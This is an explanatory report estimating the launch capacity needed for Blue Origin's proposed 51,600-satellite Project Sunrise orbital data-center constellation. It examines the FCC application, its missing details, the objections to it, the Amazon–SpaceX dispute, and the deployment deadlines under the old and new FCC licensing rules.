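# Launch capacity needed to deploy Blue Origin's 51,600-satellite Project Sunrise constellation

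## What Blue Origin asked permission to launch

Project Sunrise is a plan to put data centers in orbit by Blue Origin, the American spaceflight company that Jeff Bezos founded. On 19 March 2026, the company asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates commercial radio use, for authority to launch and operate up to 51,600 satellites. They would carry solar-powered computers for artificial intelligence and other cloud work. Over 15,000 satellites were active worldwide in May 2026, counting all operators, according to *To ODC or not to ODC*, Shi and Christensen's (2026) analysis for the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space. At full size, Project Sunrise would have roughly three times as many.

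Blue Origin also builds the rocket it plans to use, a heavy launcher called New Glenn. It had flown three times by December 2026, and an explosion in May had grounded it. The number of flights Project Sunrise would need depends first on how many satellites each launch can place in the intended orbit. The rocket's lifting power and the room under its nose cone limit that number. A spread of orbits can limit it too, because a satellite burns a lot of propellant to move far from where the rocket released it.

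Launch cadence is the number of launches a rocket makes in a year. Deploying N satellites in T years, with k satellites per launch, requires a cadence of N/(k × T). For illustration, if each launch carried 100 satellites, deploying all 51,600 would take 516 launches, or about 52 a year over ten years. If mass limited the number of satellites per launch and each satellite were twice as heavy, both figures would double. Blue Origin's application gives an upper bound for N but does not specify k or T.

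### The satellites and their orbits

The basic layout comes from Blue Origin's *Application* (2026). All the satellites would fly in circular, sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 km up. A sun-synchronous orbit passes near both poles, and its plane turns once a year, so that it keeps the same angle to the Sun. The satellite needs no engine for this. Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly swings a tilted orbit around the planet's axis. For a circular orbit the rate is

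dΩ/dt = −(3/2) J₂ (R/a)² n cos i

where R is Earth's radius at the equator, a is the radius of the orbit, n is the satellite's angular speed, i is the orbit's inclination (its tilt to the equator) and J₂, about 0.00108, measures the bulge. To keep pace with the Sun the plane has to turn eastward by just under one degree a day. That requires a negative cos i, which means an orbit that runs slightly against Earth's rotation. Solving for i gives 97.4 degrees at 500 km and 103.7 degrees at 1,800 km, which matches the range of 97 to 104 degrees in the application. Earth's spin gives a rocket no help in reaching such an orbit, so the rocket carries less there than it could on an eastward flight to the same height.

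Blue Origin accepts that penalty to keep its satellites in sunlight for more of each orbit. A data center draws power around the clock, and a satellite gets its power from solar panels. In an unfavorable orbit at 500 km, a satellite spends up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute lap in Earth's shadow. To keep computing, it would need batteries for the time in shadow and extra panels to recharge them, and both add weight. A dawn-dusk orbit mostly avoids this by following the line between day and night. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) explains that satellites in this orbit cross the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time.

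The American Astronomical Society (2026) told the FCC that Blue Origin chose a nominal crossing time of 06:00 and that the satellites would be in sunlight for more than 99% of each orbit. The geometry supports that figure only for the higher orbits. At altitudes of about 1,400 km and above, a dawn-dusk orbit never passes through Earth's shadow. At 500 km, a satellite would be in shadow for up to 23 minutes per orbit during roughly three months around one of the solstices, so the lowest satellites would need sizable batteries or would have to throttle their computers for part of the year.

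Heat also affects how many satellites fit on a rocket. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite full of processors has to radiate it from exposed surfaces, and more computing requires more surface area. The American Astronomical Society notes that Project Sunrise would rely on radiative cooling. Shi and Christensen list heat dissipation among the main open technical questions for orbital data centers in general.

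Blue Origin would arrange the satellites in orbital planes of roughly 300 to 1,000 each, with the satellites in a plane following each other around the same ring. For 51,600 satellites, that means between 52 and 172 planes. A ring of 1,000 satellites at an altitude of 500 km would have one about every 43 km. Neighboring planes would sit 5 to 10 km apart in altitude, according to ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race*, a repost of a SpaceNews report. If planes at that spacing filled the whole range from 500 to 1,800 km, there would be at least 130, most with 300 to 400 satellites. They may not fill it, since the American Astronomical Society describes a set of discrete, narrow shells.

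The satellites would send their data by laser to other satellites, and from there mostly into TeraWave, a separate communications constellation that Blue Origin applied for in January 2026 and has yet to build. Cosmic Log's *Blue Origin jumps into the data center space race* (2026) gives TeraWave's planned size as 5,408 satellites. Blue Origin also mentions "other mesh backhaul networks" as a route to the ground, but doesn't name any. Unless one of those can carry the traffic, Project Sunrise is of little use until TeraWave is working, and TeraWave needs rockets too.

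The design makes little use of radio. Blue Origin wants to track and command the satellites in two parts of the Ka-band, 18.8 to 19.3 GHz for downlinks and 28.6 to 29.1 GHz for uplinks. It offers to use them on a non-interference, unprotected basis, meaning it could not interfere with other users or claim protection from their interference. The application is inconsistent about how often the radios would be on. One passage rules out planned transmissions in normal conditions, but another lists routine operations among the uses.

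### What the application leaves out

Blue Origin does not give the mass of a satellite, a launch schedule or a number of launches in the narrative of its application. It mentions its New Glenn rocket mainly as a selling point, saying that the rocket can deliver 70 metric tons "into orbit" and makes computing in space affordable. It does not specify the orbit, or whether the figure is for the version of New Glenn it has flown or the larger one it plans. It also does not say how many satellites would make up the 70 tons.

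Blue Origin explains that it is still developing the design. It intends to build several versions of the satellite, with at least three antenna arrangements, so the 51,600 satellites may never share a single mass. It also asked the FCC to excuse gaps in the paperwork. It supplied a representative sample of orbital data instead of the complete set, and promised to revise its orbital debris plan as the design settles. It had not yet sent the system's details to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency through which countries coordinate their use of frequencies.

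The full engineering description belongs in a Technical Annex to the application, which commenters found short on detail. The American Astronomical Society described the satellites as "of unspecified but presumably very large size". It complained that Blue Origin had provided neither a formal orbital debris assessment report nor, in the annex, the technical data to show that falling fragments would meet the FCC's safety limit. The society's comments cite several details from the filing, including the crossing time and a plan to dispose of all 51,600 satellites by burning them up in the atmosphere, but give no figure for mass, dimensions or design life.

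The missing debris report would normally have stated the satellites' mass and dimensions, which help determine how many launches are needed. Debris reports include these figures because the danger from falling pieces depends on what a satellite contains. Starcloud, a startup that has applied for 88,000 data-center satellites of its own, did file a report, which included how it would maintain its satellites' orbits and dispose of the satellites. Design life also affects the number of launches, because a constellation of this size would need a steady supply of replacements as satellites wore out, possibly before Blue Origin had finished launching the first set.

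SpaceNews reported, in an article reposted by ISS Tracker, that none of the companies proposing large orbital data centers, including Blue Origin, had disclosed much about their satellites or deployment schedules. Any estimate of satellites per launch therefore has to use another satellite's mass or infer one from the power the computers would need. Shi and Christensen report that such companies hope to begin deployment as early as 2027, but Blue Origin does not commit to a date in its narrative.

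Blue Origin asked to launch "up to" 51,600 satellites, which sets a maximum but doesn't commit it to launching them all. Companies have reason to request a high number, because a large authorization leaves room for a design that is still changing. Vermij, an analyst whom S&P Global quoted on the plans of SpaceX and Blue Origin, warned of a significant gap between what companies apply for at the FCC and what they actually launch. NewSpace Index's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) listed Project Sunrise at the end of July as in prototype development, with no satellites in orbit. Blue Origin had not operated any satellites of its own by May 2026, according to Shi and Christensen. The launch count for 51,600 satellites therefore covers the whole plan, which Blue Origin may never try to carry out.

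### Who decides, and where the application stands

The FCC calls this kind of request "launch and operating authority", but it regulates radio transmissions and does not license rocket launches. A US operator needs an FCC license for any satellite that transmits, even if, as here, the radio is mostly for emergencies and housekeeping. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launches, concentrating on the safety of people and property. An FCC grant would let Blue Origin operate the constellation, but New Glenn could not launch the satellites without FAA approval.

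Smith explains that the FCC makes operators deploy within a set time so that they do not hold back others who want the same frequencies. By each deadline, called a deployment milestone, a licensee must have a set share of its authorized satellites in orbit and operating. A larger authorization therefore means more satellites to launch by each deadline. For Project Sunrise's 51,600 satellites, a milestone of half would require 25,800. Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive its milestones, along with several other rules.

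The FCC accepted the application for filing on 17 April 2026 (*Applications Accepted for Filing*, 2026). This means its staff found the application, on initial review, complete enough for public comment. The FCC kept the right to return it.

Comments arrived over the following weeks, many of them hostile. According to *NASA objects to Blue Origin’s 51,600 satellites* (Forrester, 2026), NASA welcomed several of the company's commitments, such as sharing its satellites' positions and planned maneuvers. But NASA said it could not judge whether the system would be safe, because the application had too little technical detail and no debris mitigation plan. It added that the wide range of altitudes and vague orbital details might affect launch windows, the periods in which a rocket can safely lift off. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny the application, or at least wait for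 an independently verified study from Blue Origin of the effects on astronomy. SatNews (2026) reported that DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, and the Center for Space Environmentalism, which wants a full environmental impact statement before any approval, also objected.

In *SWF publishes three FCC filings addressing recent applications for orbital data centers* (2026), the Secure World Foundation urged the FCC to defer or deny waivers until applicants supply enough detail to assess the risks at full scale. It also proposed authorizing these constellations in phases, with each expansion depending on how the satellites already in orbit had performed. Under such a license, Blue Origin would at first have to launch only a fraction of the 51,600 satellites.

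By early December 2026 the FCC had not announced a decision on Project Sunrise. On 25 November it approved Starmind, SpaceX's constellation of up to one million data-center satellites, and Smith reported that day that the FCC had approved no other company's application for orbital data centers. In the Starmind ruling the FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. If it applies the same reasoning to Blue Origin, the astronomers' objections are unlikely to block a license. The FCC will find it harder to dismiss NASA's complaint about debris, because Blue Origin has told the FCC that its debris plan is unfinished.

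## The case that it can be launched, and the case that it cannot

An FCC license would let Blue Origin operate 51,600 satellites, but whether it could launch them is a separate question. Companies argued much of that question in March 2026 over the million-satellite system, now called Starmind, that SpaceX had applied for in January. Amazon told the FCC that launching so many satellites would take centuries. Less than two weeks later, Blue Origin, a separate company with the same founder as Amazon, filed its own plan for Project Sunrise.

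### Reusable rockets and falling prices

Blue Origin's argument is mostly about price. In its application, the company says its mission is to radically reduce the cost of reaching space through reusable rockets. It credits New Glenn with a "revolutionary capability" that will let it sell computing in orbit at prices nobody could offer before. The company reasons that each extra unit of computing should cost less in orbit than on the ground, because a satellite needs no land or grid connection and its sunlight is free.

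The version of New Glenn that has flown has seven engines on its first stage and two on its second. When the first stage lands, Blue Origin recovers seven of the nine engines, but every flight still uses up a second stage. The saving depends on flying often, because more flights spread out the large fixed costs of a launch pad, a factory and a trained workforce. A company with tens of thousands of its own satellites to launch has a reason to fly often even if outside customers are scarce.

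SpaceX has already shown that this can work. Its Falcon 9 rocket also lands its first stage and discards its second, and its broadband constellation, Starlink, has given it a steady supply of satellites to launch. SpaceX had launched over 10,000 Starlink satellites by March 2026, according to its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

Blue Origin has some outside support. The space historian Robert Zimmerman, in Behind the Black's *Blue Origin files FCC application for its own 51,600 data center satellite*, thinks Blue Origin and SpaceX are best placed to make such constellations profitable because each has its own rocket. Luke Pearce of the research firm CCS Insight called Bezos's plan "far more realistic" than Musk's in RCR Wireless' *A face-off in space*, but Musk's plan has a million satellites, so the comparison is weak support. Google also agreed in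 November to pay Blue Origin to launch satellites for Project Suncatcher, its experiment in running AI systems in space (Bonk 2026, *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*).

None of them has shown that New Glenn could launch 51,600 satellites. Blue Origin's application gives a reason to expect cheaper launches, but it includes no price per kilogram or flight rate.

### The skeptics

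An unnamed critic quoted in *Bezos wants 51,600 data satellites* (Forrester, 2026) said Project Sunrise depends on FCC approval, a network nobody has built and "a rocket that's hardly flown". All three points were still true in early December.

The missing network, TeraWave, would carry most of Project Sunrise's data to the ground. Blue Origin plans to put 5,280 TeraWave satellites in low orbits and 128 in medium orbits. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* reported in October that Blue Origin was still aiming to start deploying them in the last quarter of 2027. If it uses New Glenn for both constellations, many early flights would have to carry TeraWave satellites.

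Other skeptics doubt that orbital data centers are worth launching at all. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the competition to build them "peak insanity" and said the economics do not work. He expects them to be useless for ordinary computing on Earth for decades. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea "ridiculous" and said such data centers would not matter at scale this decade. RCR Wireless quotes both. If Ray is right, Blue Origin would probably stop launching long before it ran short of launch capacity. Altman's forecast conflicts less with the company's hopes, since Pearce reports that Bezos spoke of orbital data centers arriving within a couple of decades.

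### Amazon against SpaceX

The most detailed case against launching a giant constellation came from Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite broadband business, formerly called Project Kuiper. On 6 March 2026 it petitioned the FCC to deny SpaceX's application for a million satellites. The petition cited astronomer Jonathan McDowell's count of 4,526 satellites launched worldwide in 2025, a record. At that pace, launching a million would take more than 220 years, even if every rocket carried only SpaceX's satellites. Amazon also assumed that each satellite would last five years, so SpaceX would need to launch 200,000 replacements a year, over 44 times the 2025 total, to keep the constellation at full size.

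Amazon concluded that full deployment was impossible in any reasonable time without an unprecedented increase in launch capacity. It also objected that SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines and the financial bond that backs them. SpaceX had described its satellites only in outline and had not committed to a particular number. Amazon thought this looked like an attempt to claim a large part of low orbit without really intending to fill it.

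Blue Origin also wrote to the FCC about SpaceX's plan, but did not petition against it. RCR Wireless confused Blue Origin with Amazon when it reported that Blue Origin had asked for a denial. In its reply, SpaceX lists Blue Origin's submission as comments and says Blue Origin mainly asked for the license to state that SpaceX gained no rights to particular orbits.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr responded before SpaceX did, saying that Amazon should attend to its own launch target, which it would miss by roughly 1,000 satellites, instead of filing petitions against a company that was launching thousands. Amazon was due to have half of its 3,232 satellites in orbit by 30 July, and Via Satellite (2026) reported on 11 March that it had 212. In June the FCC excused Amazon from the July target but kept the July 2029 deadline for launching the full constellation. The Next Web's *FCC gives Amazon Leo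 more time on satellite deployment* reports that satellites launched after the missed date would temporarily lose their priority in the radio spectrum.

Amazon's delay suggests how hard the job is for Blue Origin, which wants to launch about 16 times as many satellites, though the delay doesn't make Amazon's arithmetic about SpaceX wrong.

In its answer, filed on 16 March, SpaceX emphasized Amazon's missed target and accused Amazon of contradicting itself by calling the plan both unlikely to happen and a threat to competition. That accusation is weak because Amazon had argued that a license for satellites nobody builds can still do harm, since other operators have to plan around them.

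On launch capacity, SpaceX relied on Starship, the fully reusable rocket it is developing. It told the FCC that such rockets could carry "millions of tons" to orbit each year at full flight rate. If each satellite weighed two tons, a million would weigh two million tons, and launching them might take about a year instead of Amazon's 220, which assumes that launch capacity stays at its 2025 level. But SpaceX didn't say when it would reach that rate or how many launches per year it would require, so it did not refute Amazon's conclusion for the near future. SpaceX also said it would begin with far fewer satellites than the maximum.

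SpaceX treated Amazon and Blue Origin almost as one opponent, calling them "Amazon/Blue Origin" and mocking them for constellations they hoped to deploy "in the distant future". Three days later, Blue Origin applied for Project Sunrise. SpaceX then sent the FCC a copy of Amazon's petition and asked it to apply the same arguments to Blue Origin as a matter of equal treatment, arguing that the two projects were "similarly situated". Payload's *SpaceX v. Amazon Heats Up at the FCC* quotes the request.

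SpaceX had just told the FCC to reject those arguments, so it was not endorsing them. Its request made it awkward for the FCC to reject SpaceX's plan for lacking detail and then approve Blue Origin's. The FCC approved Starmind in November despite Amazon's petition.

### Amazon's arithmetic for 51,600 satellites

Project Sunrise is about one-nineteenth the size of SpaceX's proposal. Applying Amazon's method to it gives much less dramatic results:

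| Using Amazon's assumptions | Starmind | Project Sunrise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Satellites at full size | 1,000,000 | 51,600 |
| Years to launch them all at the world's 2025 rate | 221 | 11.4 |
| Replacements per year if satellites last five years | 200,000 | 10,320 |
| Replacements as a multiple of the 2025 world total | 44 | 2.3 |

Eleven years is a long time, but it is ordinary for a large engineering project. In its application, Blue Origin cites an FCC rule, since rewritten, that gave operators six years to launch half of a constellation and nine to finish it. At the 2025 world rate, launching half of Project Sunrise would take 5.7 years, just inside the six-year limit. Finishing in nine years would take about 5,700 satellites a year, 27% more than the world launched in 2025. The objection that deployment would take centuries was fair for a million satellites on Amazon's assumptions, but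 it does not apply to 51,600.

Those times leave out replacements. If satellites last five years and 4,526 are launched each year, as in 2025 worldwide, the number in orbit levels off at about 22,600, because each new satellite then only replaces one that has worn out. That is less than half of Project Sunrise's planned size. To sustain 51,600 satellites at the 2025 rate, each would have to last 11.4 years. With a ten-year life, Blue Origin would need 5,160 replacements a year, 14% more than the 2025 world total. Blue Origin has not published a design life, and five years was Amazon's assumption about SpaceX's satellites.

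Amazon's measure also makes Blue Origin's task look easier than it is, because it assumes one company could use every rocket in the world. SpaceX already launches often and owns the largest constellation in history, while Blue Origin's rocket has flown three times and is grounded. The measure is also based on the number of satellites, not their weight. If a data-center satellite weighed three times as much as the average satellite launched in 2025, launching all 51,600 would take about 34 years instead of 11 with the same lifting capacity.

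However, the industry could launch more than it did in 2025, and doubling or tripling the world's launches would be a far smaller increase than multiplying them by 44. Amazon's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt Blue Origin's capacity, but not proof that the plan is impossible.

Much of the rest of Amazon's petition also depends on the size of SpaceX's plan, including its warning that a "wall" of satellites would hinder other operators' launches. But Amazon's complaints that SpaceX's application was incomplete and speculative apply almost equally to Project Sunrise. Like SpaceX, Blue Origin supplied orbital data for a sample of satellites, left the design unfinished and asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines. Zimmerman called the waiver request "chutzpah" from a Bezos company, given Amazon's record, and could not imagine the FCC granting it.

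### Reading the number as a ceiling

The filing can also be read as a request for permission to launch up to 51,600 satellites, not a plan to launch that many. On this reading, Project Sunrise might succeed with 2,000 satellites or 20,000, so its success wouldn't depend on whether New Glenn could launch all 51,600.

Amazon Leo criticized SpaceX's wording, noting that "up to" a million satellites sets "a ceiling without a floor". A commentator in CircleID's *SpaceX proposes a million more satellites on paper* also argued that there was less to SpaceX's project than the headlines suggested, citing first the number of exceptions it had requested. RCR Wireless comes closest to making this argument about Project Sunrise, describing the application as another in a list of "paper satellites", which companies file for to reserve frequencies and orbits. Pearce took the application as a sign that Blue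 Origin was evaluating the opportunity and talking to regulators.

Blue Origin's request to be excused from the deadlines fits this reading well, since a company that fully expected to launch everything on time would need it less. It is harder to argue that Blue Origin is reserving frequencies or orbits. It had not yet filed with the International Telecommunication Union, and it offers to use its radio frequencies without protection from interference by other users. It also wanted the FCC to state explicitly that SpaceX's license conferred no rights to particular orbits, so it could hardly claim such rights for itself.

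Launch capacity still matters even if 51,600 is only a maximum. Blue Origin justifies its application partly by saying that a large constellation would relieve power grids and water supplies on the ground, and a few hundred satellites would provide very little relief. The FCC's deadlines, if they apply, would also require Blue Origin to deploy a share of the authorized satellites.

### What NASA objected to

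NASA's objection of May 2026 concerned safety in orbit. In the passages Forrester quotes, NASA does not question New Glenn's capacity. It says it made similar comments about other large constellations, and asks Blue Origin to work with it early to find ways to protect astronauts and science missions.

Amazon Leo's concern about launch windows has some bearing on how often rockets can fly. Before a launch, an operator checks that the rocket's path will not bring it too close to anything in orbit. Amazon Leo argued that a million more satellites would leave fewer safe moments to lift off and cause more last-minute cancellations, including for SpaceX. SpaceX replied that it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without significant trouble of this kind. New Glenn would face the same checks while Project Sunrise was being deployed, but neither Amazon Leo nor SpaceX estimated how many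 launches they would prevent.

### What the disagreement turns on

Whether the constellation can be launched depends largely on the deadline. Deploying 51,600 satellites over 20 years would mean launching 2,580 a year, a little over half of what the world launched in 2025, while deploying them over nine years would mean 5,733 a year. A longer schedule helps only if the satellites last long enough that the early ones don't need replacing before the last ones go up.

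The number of flights then depends on the weight and size of each satellite. Launching 5,733 satellites a year would take 57 New Glenn flights if each could carry 100, and 287 if each could carry 20. People who agree about the rocket can therefore disagree about whether the constellation can be launched, because they assume different satellite sizes.

Optimists and skeptics may well disagree about the rocket too. Optimists expect New Glenn to follow Falcon 9 to a high launch rate, while skeptics point to New Glenn's own short history. SpaceX has shown that a partly reusable rocket can fly often, but its record doesn't establish how soon Blue Origin will manage it.

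Even if New Glenn flew often, Project Sunrise would have to share the rocket with TeraWave, with Amazon Leo, a large customer, and now with Google. Google's contract brings in money that could help Blue Origin build more rockets, but it also uses flights that could have carried Blue Origin's own satellites.

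## Which FCC deadlines would apply

Blue Origin filed its application under licensing rules that the FCC voted to replace four months later. The old rules, Part 25, give a company nine years to launch its whole constellation, while the new rules, Part 100, give fourteen years to a company that seeks no priority over other users of its frequencies. Project Sunrise's timetable depends on when the FCC decides and how it rules on Blue Origin's request to have no deadlines. The FCC's approval of Starmind in November 2026 suggests that Project Sunrise would get fourteen years.

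### Six years and nine years

Under Part 25, a company must launch and operate half of its licensed satellites within six years of the FCC granting the license, and the rest within nine. If it misses a deadline, it risks forfeiting a bond and losing its authority for the satellites it hasn't launched.

The FCC sets these deadlines to prevent warehousing, which it defines as keeping "preemptive rights to use spectrum and orbital resources" without the intention, commitment or ability to build and launch the system.

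Hoarding spectrum does the most damage when a license carries priority. Under Part 25, the FCC normally handles applications for constellations like Project Sunrise in processing rounds. One company's application starts a round. The FCC publishes it with a cut-off date, and competitors who file by then join the round. Systems in the same round share frequencies by a default formula. For ten years they must also protect systems from earlier rounds against interference, and after that they share with those systems too. A company could therefore win a place in an early round and launch nothing, and companies in later rounds would still have to plan for its satellites.

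### Blue Origin's case for having no deadlines

Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive both the processing round and the milestones. The FCC can waive any of its rules for good cause, which generally means the exception would serve the public interest without defeating the rule's purpose.

Blue Origin argues that a processing round is unnecessary because its satellites would leave room for other operators. It says they would need little bandwidth for tracking and commands, and their transmitters could switch frequencies to avoid interfering with other systems. The company cites four FCC decisions from 2005 to 2016 that waived the procedure for systems that would not prevent others from using the spectrum, including one for the satellite phone operator Iridium. It also cites three later cases, involving Audacy, Boeing and SpaceX, in which the FCC chose not to open a new round.

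Blue Origin argues that the FCC's milestones, which are meant to prevent companies from hoarding spectrum, would serve no purpose in its case. It seeks no priority and offers to operate without protection from interference, so in its view "there can be no spectrum warehousing concerns".

This is a good argument as far as radio spectrum is concerned. If Blue Origin never launched a satellite, other operators could use the same frequencies freely. Even if it launched all 51,600, their satellites would have priority over its own.

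But Blue Origin's argument for the waiver leaves out orbital resources, which the FCC's definition of warehousing also covers. An FCC license would not give Blue Origin a preemptive right to its orbits, but other operators would still have to plan around the authorized satellites, as Amazon Leo argued about SpaceX's million satellites. A deadline limits how long they must plan around satellites that may never be launched.

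Blue Origin's precedents are also less helpful here, because the seven decisions it cites all concern processing rounds. It names no case in which the FCC lifted the milestones. Instead, it argues that a waiver would fit the aims of reforms the FCC proposed in October 2025. In that proposal, the FCC doubted the value of requiring a bond from a system that would neither exclude others nor seek priority. For the milestones, however, it proposed only longer deadlines, which is less than Blue Origin requested.

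In the rulemaking that followed, Blue Origin supported the longer deadlines. It suggested that if the FCC dropped its bond requirement, the agency should screen out speculative proposals in other ways, such as asking for funding documents or contracts. The narrative of Blue Origin's Project Sunrise application contains neither.

### The new timetable

The FCC adopted Part 100 on 22 July 2026, and its press release (2026) lists all three commissioners as approving it. *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the rulemaking the most comprehensive rewrite of the satellite licensing rules in decades.

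Systems in a processing round keep the deadlines of six and nine years. A constellation outside one gets four deadlines, all counted from the date of the grant:

- one satellite within seven years
- 10% of the authorized satellites within nine years
- 50% within twelve years
- 100% within fourteen years

The FCC took these periods from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) so that an operator could plan its launches around a single timetable. Blue Origin had argued for aligning the two sets of deadlines for the same reason, and Amazon Leo also supported the change. The ITU enforces its own milestones in certain frequency bands, so an FCC waiver might not free Blue Origin from all deadlines.

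Viasat, a satellite operator, objected that longer deadlines would tempt companies to request more satellites than they could launch. It said smaller systems would then have to make room for large constellations that might never exist. The FCC replied that this risk is lower outside a processing round, where nobody has priority, and that annual regulatory fees still discourage companies from holding licenses they don't need.

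This reply is consistent with much of Blue Origin's reasoning about spectrum. The FCC agreed that a system without priority poses less risk of hoarding, but concluded that such a system should get more time and still face a deadline. The reply answers Viasat less convincingly, because an extra five years makes it easier to request as many as 51,600 satellites.

Part 100 also makes processing rounds voluntary. A company that asks to join one accepts a bond and the shorter timetable in exchange for priority. In *Ground Control to Major Reform*, written for the law firm Holland & Knight, Perry and Goel (2026) advise the industry to rethink its assumptions about licensing strategy given these changes. The choice of whether to join is easy for Blue Origin, because it has already told the FCC that it doesn't want priority.

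### How the clock runs

Under Part 100, meeting the seven-year deadline would require Blue Origin to notify the FCC that a satellite has operated for 90 days without a break. To be safe, the company would have to launch that satellite at least three months before the deadline. Missing the deadline would end the license automatically.

Under Part 100, a conditional grant lets a company start work toward deployment while it finishes paperwork such as its plan for limiting orbital debris. That could suit Blue Origin, whose debris plan is still incomplete. But the milestones would run from the date of the conditional grant, not the final license, so finishing the paperwork later wouldn't give Blue Origin more time to meet them.

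Approval in phases, which the Secure World Foundation proposed, would reduce what Blue Origin has to launch early on, but it has a similar drawback. Under Part 100, when the FCC later raises the number of satellites in a license, the original deadlines apply to the larger number. Suppose the FCC licensed 5,000 satellites in January 2027 and increased the total to 51,600 in January 2032. Blue Origin would then have to launch 5,160 satellites by 2036 instead of 500, and it would have nine years instead of fourteen to complete the enlarged constellation.

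The milestones count satellites that are in orbit and operating. On that wording, a satellite that wears out before a deadline no longer counts toward it, and Blue Origin would have to launch a replacement. A longer timetable gives the company more time to launch, but if the satellites have short lives, more of them will need replacing before the final count.

The license would last 20 years from the grant by default, another change that Blue Origin supported. Under Part 25, constellation licenses generally run for 15 years, starting when the operator reports that a satellite is in orbit and working as authorized. If Blue Origin took all 14 years to build Project Sunrise, it would have six years to run the full constellation before needing a renewal.

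### When the new rules start

The order adopting Part 100 doesn't set an effective date. The FCC told its Space Bureau, which licenses satellites, to announce one in a public notice, and allowed different rules to take effect on different days. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether the milestone rules had taken effect or, if not, when they would.

The FCC will decide each pending application under the rules in force on the day it acts, regardless of when the company filed. If it rules on Project Sunrise before Part 100 takes effect, Part 25 governs. After that, the Space Bureau will try to apply Part 100's review process to applications filed under Part 25. The Bureau can let companies add any information the new rules require, and the FCC said the Bureau should not put an application out for public comment again just because of those additions.

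Blue Origin would not get a faster answer under the FCC's new processing times. The news site FODNews pointed out that they do not automatically cover applications already before the FCC, including SpaceX's. The Space Bureau may let some companies withdraw and refile under Part 100, but they would not get their fees back.

Blue Origin could still face the old deadlines of six and nine years after Part 100 takes effect. One way this could happen is if the FCC refuses to waive the processing round. Under the transition rules, an application that was subject to a round when it was filed stays in that round, and systems in a round keep the old deadlines.

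The other is an early grant under Part 25 in which the FCC waives the processing round but not the milestones, although Blue Origin wants relief from both. Once Part 100 took effect, many companies licensed outside a processing round could switch to the fourteen-year timetable. But the FCC generally offers that option only if it did not waive the processing-round rules to grant the license, so the waiver Blue Origin requested would exclude it. The company could still ask for more time, because the FCC kept the discretion to review deadlines case by case, but it would have no general right to switch.

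Both outcomes look avoidable. The FCC could write the longer timetable into the license as a condition, whichever rules it was using.

### The Starmind precedent

SpaceX had also asked for an exemption from the milestones, but the FCC set deadlines when it approved Starmind on 25 November 2026. SpaceX must have one satellite operating by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by 25 November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, confirms the 2033, 2038 and 2040 deadlines.

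Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million. The accounts can be reconciled because, under Part 100's standard rules, a company that misses the last deadline keeps the satellites it has launched but loses the right to add more. The 2040 deadline would then limit how long SpaceX can keep adding satellites, but would not require it to launch all one million. SpaceX also has to report twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has taken out of service.

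The four dates are seven, nine, twelve and fourteen years after the grant, the same intervals as in Part 100's standard timetable. The FCC could have applied Part 100 directly or, if the new milestone rules were not yet in force, waived Part 25's deadlines and made the new ones a condition of the license. Blue Origin would face the same dates either way.

Starmind is a close precedent because the two companies asked for nearly the same thing. Both systems would send their data mainly by laser and keep radio for tracking and commands. The FCC approved SpaceX to use the same frequencies Blue Origin wants, also without protection from interference and without interfering with others. In its February notice on the Starmind application, the FCC recorded that SpaceX, like Blue Origin, planned several versions of its satellites. Since the FCC set deadlines for SpaceX on these facts, it would need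 a reason to exempt Blue Origin from deadlines, or to hold it to nine years when SpaceX got fourteen for a constellation 19 times as large.

The approval was only partial. AiSeek's *FCC authorizes up to 1 million SpaceX Starmind satellites* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports that the FCC put off a decision on whether SpaceX could move dead satellites from above 600 km into graveyard orbits, where they would stay out of the way of working satellites instead of burning up in the atmosphere. Blue Origin plans to burn up all of its satellites, so it doesn't need this permission. But the deferral shows that the FCC will license a constellation before settling every question about disposal, which may encourage a company with an unfinished debris plan.

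Altitude could be a bigger problem for Blue Origin. SpaceX applied for orbits between 500 and 2,000 km, but EconoTimes reports that the approved ones lie between 500 and 1,002 km. Blue Origin wants to go as high as 1,800 km, and the FCC might not approve its highest orbits. If the FCC therefore authorized fewer satellites, the number due at each milestone would fall in proportion.

The FCC has said it is still reviewing other orbital data-center proposals and will decide them under its regular procedures. Its decision about another company does not require it to set the same deadlines for Project Sunrise, but if it approves the constellation, a fourteen-year deadline is most likely.

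### What a grant in January 2027 would require

The table shows how many satellites Blue Origin would need in operation by 1 January of each year under the two timetables, assuming the FCC approved all 51,600 on 1 January 2027.

| Deadline | Six and nine years | Fourteen years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2033 | 25,800 | none |
| 2034 | – | 1 |
| 2036 | 51,600 | 5,160 |
| 2039 | – | 25,800 |
| 2041 | – | 51,600 |

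The two timetables differ most at the start of 2036, when Blue Origin would need the whole constellation in place under the shorter one but only a tenth of it under the longer one. Extra time in the early years would help the company most, because its rocket is new and it has not finished designing the satellites.

The longer timetable requires far more satellites per year at the end than at the start. If Blue Origin did no more than each deadline required, it would have 5,160 satellites in orbit at the start of 2036. It would then have to add 6,880 a year for three years and 12,900 a year for the last two. The final rate is nearly three times the number of satellites launched worldwide in 2025. Launching at a steady pace for all fourteen years would take about 3,690 satellites a year, not counting replacements, and would comfortably meet the earlier deadlines.

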